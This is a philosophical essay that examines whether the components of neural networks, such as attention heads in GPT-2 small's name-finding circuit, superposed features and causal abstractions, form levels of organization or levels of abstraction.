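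When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the preference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. However, mutual manipulability requires only that some change to a component change the whole, and the more selective experiment produced such a change. An experimenter who tried only the full knockout would probably conclude that name movers hardly matter.

On the weak reading, on which any component counts, the contradiction follows as it did in the retina:

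1. Heads 9.9 and 8.6 are components of the circuit and neither is a component of the other, so they are at the same level.
2. The matrix is also a component of the circuit. It is not a component of head 8.6, nor is head 8.6 a component of it, so they are at the same level too.
3. If being at the same level is transitive, the matrix is at the same level as head 9.9.
4. But the matrix is a component of head 9.9, so it is at a lower level.

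If we count only direct components, we avoid the contradiction but get the odd results again. The value-output matrices of the two heads can never share a level, although they have the same shape and do the same kind of job. Head 8.6 writes a signal that the query matrix of head 9.9 then reads, and the signal and the matrix can't share a level either, much like glutamate and the binding site it attaches to.

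The circuit also raises a problem that was less plain in the retina. Wang and colleagues sort the heads into classes. If each class is itself a component of the circuit, then head 9.9 is a component of the name mover class and head 8.6 is a component of a different class, so the two heads are no longer at the same level. Whether they share a level therefore depends on whether we treat a class as a working part or as a convenient label for several heads, and the experiments are compatible with either view.

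The dilemma is a problem for anyone who thinks that membership in the circuit determines which components are at the same level. It matters little to someone who uses "the level of heads" to mean all 144 heads in the model, because the architecture provides a further reason to group the heads together, which Eronen says composition does not.

#### What counts as a part of a head

The value-output matrix also shows that the functional parts of a head need not be its architectural parts. GPT-2 small stores a value matrix and an output matrix separately. For any invertible matrix *R*, we could change both in ways that cancel out:

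*W*(output) · *W*(value) = (*W*(output) · *R*) · (*R*⁻¹ · *W*(value))

The stored numbers would differ, but everything the head writes would stay the same. The product is therefore a better candidate for a working part than either of the matrices the designers specified. Wang and colleagues tested what the product does by passing the vectors of names through it and on to the output. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

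Two other heads in the circuit, the negative name movers, also attend to names but make those names less likely as the model's answer. They have the same four types of matrix as head 9.9. Any rule that ranks heads by their architecture will therefore give name movers and negative name movers the same rank, even though they have opposite effects on the answer.

### Where the circuit ends

Circuits also mix parts of very different sizes. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks untouched while they looked for important heads. Knocking out any single MLP block except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. A complete account would therefore include MLP blocks as well as heads, and in GPT-2 small an MLP block has about 24 times as many weights as a head. Miller and colleagues list earlier studies whose circuits combine heads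 with single neurons, and a head has about 128 times as many weights as a neuron. Others built circuits from whole layers or from features. The direct components of a circuit can therefore differ greatly in size, as a rod's outer segment and a loose ion do.

Which parts belong to the circuit is less certain than the diagram of 26 heads suggests. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is how well the circuit does the task when everything outside it is knocked out. The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. They also removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the two. The two behaved alike when the sets were random or consisted of whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets that made the two differ most, they found gaps as large as 87 percent of the model's original preference, so the circuit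 leaves out something that the model can use.

The 87 percent faithfulness score also depends on how one removes the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced each removed head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues tried other methods that seemed just as reasonable and got scores above 100 percent or below zero. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on a particular sentence.

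Some of these choices change which behavior the circuit explains. Replacing outputs with their average preserves whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, while setting outputs to zero removes that too. A circuit found with zeros must therefore include the parts that cause the model to produce a name at all. Mechanists can easily accept this, since they have always said that a mechanism is a mechanism for something. But the description "the circuit for indirect object identification" is incomplete unless it specifies the comparison.

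Other choices seem more like picking a point on a continuous scale. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counted the connections needed to reach different degrees of faithfulness on this task. Its standard model needed 1,000 connections for 85 percent, 4,000 for 90 percent and 16,000 for 95 percent. A second model, trained to resist adversarial inputs, needed 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 for the same percentages. Two researchers who chose different cut-offs would disagree about which connections are parts of the standard model's circuit and about how much simpler the second model's circuit is.

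The wording of the sentences also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on one form of sentence and tested them on others. In one set of results, a circuit found on sentences that name the recipient first ("Mary and John") scored 0.87 on such sentences but 0.54 when the order was reversed. A circuit found on the reversed order scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the two orders. So a circuit's task can be narrower than its name implies. It can also be broader. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and concludes that part of it is a general routine for copying one item from a list of options.

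#### Same task, different parts

These doubts might all come from the methods. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold the method fixed and compare models. They run a model on two sentences, copy the activity of a set of heads from the first run into the second, and check whether the model now gives the first sentence's answer. The circuit's size is the number of heads in the smallest set for which this succeeds often enough. This number is much smaller than 26 because the set needs only enough heads to carry the answer, and leaves out most of those that help to work it out.

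He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, all trained with one recipe and differing only in their random starting point. All six got at least 98.9 percent of the cases right. GPT-2 small needed three of its 144 heads, since no pair was enough, while each of the other five had exactly one pair that was enough. With a stricter threshold of 95 percent, the number of heads needed varied between two and three even among models that differed only in their starting point. The team also trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached perfect accuracy, but ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

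This is closer to the critics' example of whales and yeast. The networks have identical architectures and do the same thing, but the circuits that do it have different numbers of parts. This difference may be less significant than it looks, because the count depends on a threshold. If a pair of heads slips from just above 95 percent to just below, the circuit grows from two heads to three, although almost nothing has changed. In one language model, the circuit's size went from two to three and back during the second half of training, with no matching change in accuracy. Finding that the networks use different kinds of heads, arranged in different ways, would be stronger evidence than a difference in counts.

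This does not make claims about circuits arbitrary. After fixing the definition, He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 by experiment. A researcher can establish that a particular set of heads carries an answer in a particular model. But it does not follow that networks in general share a level of circuits, each made of the same kinds of parts.

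### Are features composed of neurons?

Many interpretability researchers would rather treat features than heads as the parts of a network. Rabiza describes features as "essentially linear combinations of neuron activations", so it is natural to put them one level above neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes its method as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole.

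A small example shows what the relation involves. Suppose a network has two neurons but must represent three features. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the activity of neuron 1, and the second is the activity of neuron 2 (we allow negative activity to keep the arithmetic simple). When several features are present, the network adds their vectors. To measure how strongly a feature is present, it multiplies each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds the results.

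| Features present | Activity of the neurons | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 | Readout of feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readouts as zero, it reads a feature perfectly when only that one is present, reads two at half strength when both are present, and loses all three when all are present. This arrangement, which researchers call superposition, therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks trained on artificial data arrange features this way, in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes, but it cautions that it is very unclear how far the results extend to real networks.

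Neuron 1 helps represent all three features, and neuron 2 helps represent two of them. Raising neuron 1's activity by 0.2 raises the readout of feature 1 by 0.2 and lowers the other two readouts by 0.1 each, so we can't adjust feature 1 through neuron 1 alone without changing the other two features.

Sharing parts doesn't by itself rule out composition. An artery can belong to more than one system of the body, and an attention head can belong to several circuits. But linear combination can run in both directions. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each feature is a linear combination of the neurons, and each neuron is also a linear combination of the features. For example, adding the two feature vectors gives a multiple of (1, 0), which is neuron 1 on its own. If being a linear combination of things meant being composed of them, neurons would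 be composed of features and features of neurons. Nothing can be a proper part of its own part, so being a linear combination of things can't be the same as being composed of them.

Experiments don't settle whether a neuron is a component of a direction or the direction is a component of the neuron. In the example with three features, changing neuron 1 changes the readout of feature 1, and presenting an input with feature 1 changes neuron 1. These results satisfy the second and third conditions of mutual manipulability, whichever of the two we call the component. Only the first condition, that one is part of the other, could decide the matter. We can check that condition with a microscope for a rod and a channel, but for a neuron and a direction the only evidence is the arithmetic we started with.

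With two features in two neurons, the relation between features and neurons is a change of coordinates, like describing a walk by how far it goes north and east or by how far it goes northeast and northwest. These are two ways of dividing the same walk, so the northeast part isn't made of a northern and an eastern part in any sense that would put it at a higher level.

A defender of composition might point out that superposition is not quite a change of coordinates. Three feature strengths can't merely redescribe the activity of two neurons, since there are more strengths than neurons. In fact, the neurons' activity doesn't determine the strengths. The three feature directions add up to zero, so feature 1 alone at strength 1 produces the same activity, (1, 0), as all three features at strengths 2, 1 and 1. To choose between these two combinations we need a further assumption, usually that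 few features are present at once.

The state of all the neurons settles only the readouts, and what we can infer from them about the input depends on which features tend to occur together in the data. This counts against composition, because if neurons made up features in the ordinary way, their state should settle which features were present. Realization is a better word for the relation. The neurons' activity makes it the case that the network represents a feature, partly because of how the network was trained and on what data, just as a fish's shape makes it camouflaged partly because of the leaves around it. The layer's whole pattern of activity does have parts, and we can divide it by neuron or by feature.

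Rabiza's example from language models fits this reading. Bricken and colleagues separated the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, such as ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text (the number depends partly on a setting that the researchers choose). A human judge who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. This is a strong reason to study features, because it shows that they are a more useful way to divide the activity. The result would show this whether features and neurons were on the same level, on different levels, or not on levels at all.

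*Toy Models of Superposition* also found neurons that respond to a single feature, and in this one case features do line up with architectural parts. But such a feature is the activity of one neuron and isn't composed of several, so the case doesn't support a level of features above a level of neurons.

### Features that spread over layers

The same feature can appear in many layers of a network, since information written to the residual stream in an early layer stays there until something cancels it. This counts against the idea that features form a level inside the layers, because each feature in such a level ought to belong to a particular layer.

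In the name-finding circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers in layers 9 and 10 away from the place where John's name first occurred. The S-inhibition heads don't attend to that place themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy its position from earlier heads, so they replaced the earlier heads' output with output from sentences in which the position was different. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by at least 88 percent as much as interfering with the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but keeping the position had an effect less than 8 percent as large. So information about a word's position passes through three groups of heads and several layers before it affects the answer.

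We could describe this as one feature with parts in several layers, or as several features with the same content. On the first description, the feature isn't part of any single layer, so features can't be a level below layers. On the second, each feature belongs to a layer, but the researchers care about the content the features share, and depth in the network doesn't identify that content.

It can also be unclear where a feature starts. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier with a detector for dogs' heads. The layers just before it detect snouts, fur and eyes. A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activity, can combine these and predict the presence of a dog's head very accurately, even though the network may not yet have combined them. Researchers who rely on probes alone could therefore place the feature a layer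 or more too early. An intervention can help by showing whether later parts of the network use the combination or only the separate parts.

### Could a network have organs?

Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, hopes that features and circuits will turn out to be the small parts of larger structures. Anatomists describe an animal in terms of hearts and respiratory systems rather than vein by vein, and Olah quotes a 2021 study on whether an artificial network might have anything comparable. He presents the idea as very speculative, and offers it partly as a way to deal with large models, which may have far more features than anyone could examine one at a time.

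The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. Some of them have branches, which are sets of neurons that run side by side for several layers with no connections between the sets. When researchers trained such networks, neurons with related functions ended up in the same branch, somewhat as they do in regions of the brain. This grouping appeared only where the designers had built in branches, and it broke down in later layers. A small experiment on networks without branches found a similar organization implicit in the connection strengths, but the neurons varied along several dimensions at once instead of forming separate groups. Olah prefers this result to the branches. It is less encouraging for someone looking for organs, because gradual variation leaves no clear borders between them.

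There is less evidence from language models. Some neurons seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language, which suggests families of features that vary by token and by language. Olah thinks superposition hides most other structure of this kind. A network loses least by superposing features that seldom occur together, so features that share neurons will often be unrelated. Clusters of neurons would then be a poor guide to clusters of functions. If so, any organs would consist of features, and researchers would have to separate the features before they could find the organs.

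Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect organs in living things. He imagined two watchmakers who are both interrupted as they work. One builds stable subassemblies and loses only the piece in hand, while the other has to start the whole watch again. By the same reasoning, evolution should favour systems made of nearly independent parts, which in turn have parts of their own. The argument transfers badly to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling the network from finished pieces. Some training methods do interrupt the network by switching off random units at each step, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other heads take over when the name movers fail. If they are right, the interruptions produced spare parts in the network, which makes it harder to tell which parts perform the task.

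Even a clear success for Olah's programme wouldn't show that neural networks have levels of organization. Suppose researchers found a group of features in some model that worked together, had few connections with the rest, and handled everything to do with people's names. The group would be a whole with parts and would deserve a name. But for there to be a level of such groups, comparable to a level of organs, the rest of the network would have to divide into similar groups, and other networks would have to divide in the same way. Living things don't fully meet this standard either, since a yeast cell, unlike a whale, has no organs.

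Olah treats the comparison between networks as a separate question, which he calls universality. Many features of image classifiers recur from one model to another. If circuits and larger structures recur too, understanding one network will help with the next; otherwise, he thinks researchers may have to concentrate on a few models that matter most to society. In the results from He and colleagues, one small circuit recurred only partly across the five sister models. Each model had a single pair of heads that carried the answer, but at the stricter threshold some models needed a third head.

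## Does the criticism reach levels of abstraction?

Researchers sort both the parts of networks and descriptions of networks into levels. They call a description "high-level" because it leaves out detail, and the argument against sorting parts into levels doesn't directly apply to that ranking.

Potochnik explains that abstractness belongs to representations and varies independently of size and composition. A description of only large things and long stretches of time leaves out many details, but so does a description of only how a few particles affect their neighbours, because it omits how the particles relate to anything larger. Likewise, a full list of one neuron's weights omits the rest of the network, and a network's test score omits all of its weights.

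The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Potochnik cites, concluded that levels of organization are untenable but that levels of abstraction are useful, with Marr's three levels as a prime example. Potochnik agrees that levels of abstraction may help in some research, but she objects that people often confuse them with levels of composition and that they order descriptions only partly. Adding details to any description makes it less abstract, but if two descriptions have different kinds of detail added, we may be unable to say which is more abstract.

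### Marr's three questions

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who recommend Marr's scheme to people who study neural networks, illustrate its three questions with a cash register:

- **Computational level:** what does the system do? The register adds.
- **Algorithmic level:** how does it represent the information, and what steps does it take? It might use decimal digits, starting with the smallest column and carrying to the next, or it might use binary or Roman numerals.
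- **Implementation level:** what carries out the steps? It could be gears or a silicon chip.

All three answers are about the whole register. The carrying rule isn't part of addition the way a gear is part of the machine. We can also ask the same questions about a part, and the table gives the answers for the name-finding circuit in GPT-2 small and for one of its name mover heads.

| | The whole circuit | One name mover head |
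| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it do? | Completes the sentence with the right name | Raises the probability of the remaining name |
| By what steps? | Finds the repeated name, steers attention away from it, copies the other name | Scores the earlier tokens, attends to the name that scores highest, copies it |
| What carries out the steps? | Mainly 26 attention heads | The head's four matrices |

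Each column of the table covers one thing, and the rows are the questions we ask about it. It is easy to confuse changing the question with changing the thing, because the last answer about the circuit names the heads that make it up. Someone who then asks what one of those heads does has changed both.

He, Achterberg and colleagues seem to make this mistake themselves. To show why research should start at the computational level, they cite Marr's remark that someone interested in how birds fly should begin with aerodynamics rather than feathers. They then say that we should study flocking at the level of the group, because we can't discover a rule such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" from a single bird. Marr's point is about which question to ask first, whereas the point about flocking is about composition. The flocking rule describes what each bird does, so it is closer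 to an algorithm than to an account of what the flock computes.

Marr's scheme supports two inferences even if a system's parts don't form layers. If we know what task the system performs, we can rule out algorithms that don't perform it, and if we know what the system is made of, we can rule out algorithms that it couldn't run. Both inferences rest on realization, because the parts have to run the algorithm and the algorithm has to perform the task.

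Potochnik adds that the scheme applies only to systems that process information, and that it would lose much of its value if computational models of cognition proved to be of limited use. That risk is smaller for neural networks, which are computer programs. But a network might still have no algorithm short enough for people to understand, and then people would learn little more from an account of its steps than from a list of its weights.

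### Where interpretability belongs in the scheme

Researchers who use Marr's levels disagree about where to put mechanistic interpretability. He, Achterberg and colleagues say that much of the earlier interpretability research concentrated on implementation, with some work beginning on algorithms. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) also places mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, and behavioural tests at the computational level. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, agree about mechanistic interpretability. They put prompting experiments at the computational level and think the two approaches meet at the algorithmic level.

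Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, divide the levels differently. They place weights and activation functions at one extreme and the relation between inputs and outputs at the other. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the processes in between, which they identify with Marr's algorithmic level.

Researchers also disagree about which level a single finding belongs to. Jumelet describes training a probe to distinguish singular from plural nouns using a model's internal activity. The trained probe also shows which units matter most for grammatical number. Jumelet places probing at the algorithmic level, but He, Achterberg and colleagues give "here is a set of neurons encoding the number of the subject" as an example of a claim about implementation.

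Holtzman and Tan's example of work on implementation is also odd. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition and found that the networks turn the numbers into rotations around a circle. This result describes how the networks represent numbers and what steps they take, which answers Marr's second question. Holtzman and Tan themselves call this work reverse engineering an algorithm.

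Most of this disagreement comes from applying the scheme loosely. Marr sorted questions about a system, while these papers mainly sort research methods, and one method can help answer several questions. Wang and colleagues used interventions to find both the steps GPT-2 small follows to choose a name and the attention heads that carry them out. If we sort their claims instead of their method, the claims about steps belong to the algorithmic level and the claims about heads belong to the implementation level.

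But the scheme is also ambiguous, even when used carefully. Marr's third question is about the physical system, and an attention head is a set of numbers and operations that a chip carries out, not a physical device. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example, in which one causal model describes hardware acting on bits of memory and a less detailed one describes the assembly code that the hardware runs. Someone who wants to know how the chip works could call the whole network an algorithm, while someone who wants to know how the network chooses a name could call the heads its implementation. Both are right as long as they specify what realizes what, because "the implementation level" has no fixed place in a network until someone does.

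### Levels of explanation

One way to give levels of description more substance is to tie them to explanation. In their introduction to the essay collection *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) treat a level as a class of answers to explanatory questions. Explanations at the same level tend to exclude each other, but explanations at different levels needn't. For example, a lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of a bushfire, since it is very unlikely that both started it. Climate change and extreme weather can also explain the fire without competing with either.

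Robertson and Wilson distinguish these levels from mere degrees of detail, which they think are too easy to produce. If leaving out any detail produced a new level, we could make one by dropping a decimal place from every number in a description, and we would learn nothing from it. Similarly, rounding all of a neural network's weights gives a more abstract description of the network, but doesn't explain anything that the exact weights left unexplained.

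This suggests that we can test whether two accounts of a network are at the same level by checking whether they compete. Researchers have found more than one way that networks do modular addition, including two called the clock and the pizza. The claim that a particular network uses the clock competes with the claim that it uses the pizza, but neither claim competes with a list of the network's weights.

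Competition alone can't determine whether two answers are at the same level, though. Robertson and Wilson model "at the same level as" as an equivalence relation, which has to be transitive, and competition isn't transitive. "A match started the fire" competes with both "lightning started the fire" and "lightning started the fire at two o'clock", but the two claims about lightning don't compete with each other. Robertson and Wilson leave the criterion to particular theories of explanation.

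### When one causal model abstracts from another

The theory of causal abstraction defines "higher level" much more exactly. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) ask when a high-level causal model, such as one about a person's beliefs and desires, is faithful to a low-level one, such as one about neurons firing.

A causal model has variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. It also has background conditions, which it doesn't explain. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a value that the experimenter chooses.

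Let *L* be the low-level model and *H* the high-level one. A function τ translates every state of *L* into a state of *H*. Two more functions, τ′ and ω, translate background conditions and interventions. *H* abstracts from *L* only if, for every background condition *u* and every allowed intervention *i*,

τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)) = *H*(τ′(*u*), ω(*i*))

On the left, we intervene on the low-level model, let it settle, and translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then intervene on the high-level model. Both procedures must give the same result.

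Beckers and Halpern added conditions to an earlier definition because it let two different models each count as a higher-level description of the other, which they think shouldn't be possible. Suppose *X*2 copies *X*1 in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. Experimenters may set only *X*1 in the first model, and in the second may only set both variables to the same value. If the interventions can be paired freely, each model counts as a translation of the other under the earlier definition.

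Their remedy is to let τ determine ω. An intervention on *L* counts as setting a high-level variable to some value only if the low-level states it leaves possible translate into exactly the high-level states with that value. Suppose 99 people vote in three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only the number of yes votes in each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group sets its total. Making one person vote yes rules out a total of zero but doesn't set the total to a particular value, so this intervention has no translation.

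Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every state of *H*. Otherwise the "high-level" model could contain states with no counterpart in the low-level model and so be the more detailed of the two.

The definition doesn't mention size or parts. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model gives an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level model gives its kinetic and potential energy. Both models describe the same object, and its energy isn't a larger thing composed of its mass and velocity. The example also shows that an abstraction may hold only for some interventions. Changing the mass alone changes both energies but doesn't determine the value of either, so Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

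Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction, a stricter kind, to be the most common in practice. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, the clusters don't overlap, and the high-level model ignores any variables left over. This is closer to a whole with parts. They conjectured that, given a few minor technical conditions, any abstraction that permits every high-level intervention is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that aren't, but whether they refute the conjecture depends on what the technical conditions are.

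### A worked example

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied these definitions to neural networks with only small changes in presentation. A very small network shows what the definitions require and why Geiger and colleagues later extended them.

The network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Write *s* for *a* + *b*. The network has two hidden units:

- *u*1 = *s* + *c*
- *u*2 = *s* − *c*

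The network outputs *u*1. The proposed high-level model computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. No single unit holds *a* + *b*, but we can recover it by averaging the two units, since *S* = (*u*1 + *u*2)/2.

To test the model, we use an interchange intervention, which gives part of the network the value it would have had on a different input. The first input is (1, 2, 3), so *S* is 3. The second is (4, 5, 1), so *S* is 9. We want to change *S* from 3 to 9 during the first run and leave everything else unchanged. The units also carry *c*, which equals (*u*1 − *u*2)/2 and must stay at 3, so the units must become 9 + 3 and 9 − 3.

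| Run | *u*1 | *u*2 | *S* | Network's output | High-level prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Input (4, 5, 1) | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Input (1, 2, 3), with only *S* from the second run | 12 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Input (1, 2, 3), with both units from the second run | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

The network matches the high-level model's prediction in the third row but not in the last, because copying both units also copies the second input's *c*. Under the original definition, the cluster of both units would belong to *S* alone, and the last row would count as a legitimate way to set *S* to 9, so the abstraction would fail.

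Geiger and colleagues describe this as a shortcoming of the older theory, because interpretability researchers typically look for features spread over overlapping sets of neurons. Their own theory allows interventions that change one quantity and preserve another, even when the same neurons carry both.

*S* is one of the two quantities that the pair of units carries. The pair is a larger whole with units as parts, but *S* is neither a unit nor such a whole. It still belongs to a model that is higher-level in an exact sense, and an experiment could have shown that model to be wrong.

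### What makes the model "higher"

We can get from the network to the high-level model in two steps. The first replaces *u*1 and *u*2 with *S* and *D*, where *D* = (*u*1 − *u*2)/2. This loses no information, because we can calculate the units' values from *S* and *D*. Geiger and colleagues call such a step a bijective translation and say that it stays at the same level of granularity. Only the second step makes the description more abstract. It drops *D* and lets the output depend on *c* directly.

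Geiger and colleagues divide any translation built from separate clusters into three operations: dropping a variable, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. In the example, we could merge *a* and *b* into a single variable that records the pair. We could also merge values and record only whether each number is odd or even. The result would still be correct. If *S* and *c* are both odd, the output is even, and this holds after the intervention too.

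The proof that three operations are enough is simple. We drop the variables outside the clusters, merge those inside each cluster, and then merge the values that the translation treats alike. But this shows only that the translation can be broken into these steps. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is an abstraction of the network, and one of their illustrations shows how easily it can fail to be one.

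The illustration is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x*1 and *x*2. One hidden unit holds the amount by which *x*1 exceeds *x*2, or zero if it doesn't. A second does the same with the numbers reversed, a third holds their sum, and the output is half the total of all three. Geiger and colleagues drop the third unit, merge the other two into one variable, and reduce that variable to two values indicating which number is larger. The high-level model then uses this variable to select the larger number.

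This model gives the right output for every pair of numbers, but it fails an interchange intervention. On the inputs 1 and 2, the first two units hold 0 and 1, the sum is 3, and the output is 2. If those two units are given the values they have on the inputs 7 and 2, which are 5 and 0, the network outputs (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4. The switch model predicts 1, because the switch now selects the first number. The last merger discarded the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the network uses. The switch model is therefore not an exact abstraction by the paper's definition, unless nobody intervenes on the merged variable.

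With that correction, the theory does deflate "higher level". One model is higher than another if we can reach it by dropping and merging, and the interventions still match. "Higher" then labels a relation between models, as the deflationists in biology would like. The relation can also hold where nobody would have spoken of levels before. For example, we get a higher-level model of a network if we keep one neuron in the last layer, drop all the other hidden neurons, and link the remaining one directly to the network's inputs and outputs. This is a model of something very small, which Potochnik's view of abstraction allows.

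### Descriptions that cannot be ranked

Potochnik's other complaint, that abstraction gives only a partial ordering, does apply to causal abstraction. Robertson and Wilson note that the philosopher Christian List's levels of explanation are also typically only partially ordered, whereas a scale puts everything in a single order.

In one example, Beckers and Halpern use a grid of 10,000 pixels, each black or white. We could describe the grid by the number of black pixels in its upper half, or by the number in its left half. Both descriptions are more abstract than a list of the pixels, but we can't work out either number from the other.

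Suppose two descriptions are at the same level whenever neither is more abstract than the other. The upper-half count is then at the same level as the left-half count. A third description, which records only whether the upper-half count is odd or even, is also at the same level as the left-half count, since we can't work out either from the other. If being at the same level is transitive, the third description is at the same level as the upper-half count. But it is more abstract, because we can work it out from the upper-half count and not the other way round.

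This is Eronen's same-level dilemma again, with the left-half count in place of the cone, so turning from things to descriptions doesn't avoid it.

A stricter rule would put two descriptions at the same level only if each can be translated into the other without loss, as with (*u*1, *u*2) and (*S*, *D*). This relation is transitive, but it groups only descriptions that give the same information, so the two pixel counts would no longer share a level.

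One could instead assign levels by the amount of detail. Both counts have 5,001 possible values, so they would be at the same level. But so would every other variable with 5,001 possible values, whether it described a grid or a brain. If two variables shared a level, we could infer only that they had the same number of possible values.

Causal abstraction offers a more useful way to compare two networks than any of these rules, because we can ask whether a single high-level model abstracts from both. If two networks learn modular addition with different weights and different circuits, and one model of the clock procedure passes the intervention tests on each of them, then they share that algorithm in an exact sense. Levels of mechanisms don't allow this comparison, since they rank only activities within one mechanism. But the networks share a particular model, and we can establish this without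 assigning the model to a level or deciding whether some other model is at the same level.

### How free is the choice of translation?

Each claim about causal abstraction depends on a translation, and one network can have several good ones. If we add a third hidden unit, *u*3 = *a* − *b*, to the small network, the three units carry enough information to recover *a*, *b* and *c* separately. The model that adds *a* and *b* first still passes, but so does a model that first computes *T* = *b* + *c* and then outputs *a* + *T*.

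*T* is 5 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 6 for the input (4, 5, 1). If we replace 5 with 6 in the first run and keep *a* and *c* the same, the units become 7, 1 and −2. The output is 7, as the second model predicts.

The network doesn't add any pair first, because its first unit receives all three numbers at once. Each model correctly describes what happens when we change one quantity and hold certain others fixed, so the two models are compatible.

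However, not every model passes. In the network with two hidden units, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activity, although *T* is 5 for one and 4 for the other, so no translation of those two units could recover *T*. The first model is therefore true of both networks and the second is true of only one, which is a fact about the networks.

These translations were all linear, meaning they only multiplied the units' values by fixed numbers and added the results. Most interpretability research uses linear translations, on the assumption that networks encode features as directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can then be mapped to any algorithm.

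Roughly, the translation can act as a lookup table. If no two inputs produce the same activity in a layer (the two-unit network above fails this condition), the activity identifies the input. The table can then assign to that activity whatever value the algorithm's intermediate variable would have for that input, even if the network never calculates that value.

To pass the interventions, the table also needs a pattern of activity for every possible combination of values of the algorithm's variables. The rest of the network has to turn each pattern into the output that the algorithm predicts. A layer whose units can take any real value has more than enough patterns, so someone could construct such a table as long as later layers can produce every output.

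Sutter and colleagues also tested the point experimentally. They took language models with random weights, which can't do indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They then trained flexible, non-linear translations between these models and an algorithm for the task. The random models reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

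A model with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the score can't be evidence that it runs the algorithm. An interchange intervention uses the translation to read the activity and again to write the altered activity back. If the translation is powerful enough, it can do the task itself and write in whatever activity produces the right answer.

Geiger and colleagues define granularity so that a bijective (reversible) translation stays at the same level, because it loses no information. But a complicated bijection can turn a quantity that was easy to read from the network into one that takes a great deal of computation to recover, or the reverse. Their definition therefore covers how much information a description contains, but not how hard that information is to use.

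#### Replies

The most direct reply is to allow only linear translations, which would rule out the lookup table and fits common practice. Sutter and colleagues answer that linearity is an additional assumption about how networks encode information. Once researchers give it up, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a more accurate match. Sutter and colleagues therefore think causal abstraction isn't enough on its own to explain a network. They don't conclude that it is useless, and they suggest studying how it depends on such assumptions.

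Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction as an account of what it takes to implement a computation. They argue that the most fruitful way to study implementation is in connection with generalization and prediction. On this approach, a good translation should let us predict what a network will do on inputs and under interventions that were not used to find the translation. A bare lookup table can't do this because it has no entries for new cases.

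This reply is strong against the proof, which requires only that some translation exist, but weaker against the experiment. A trained translation that has learned the naming task could predict correctly on new sentences while relying little on what the network has learned. To check for this, researchers can fit the same kind of translation to a network with random weights. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score isn't evidence of what training produced. If only the trained network passes, its learned weights must be contributing something. Sutter and colleagues' random models can serve as this control as well as an objection.

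#### Is it a matter of perspective?

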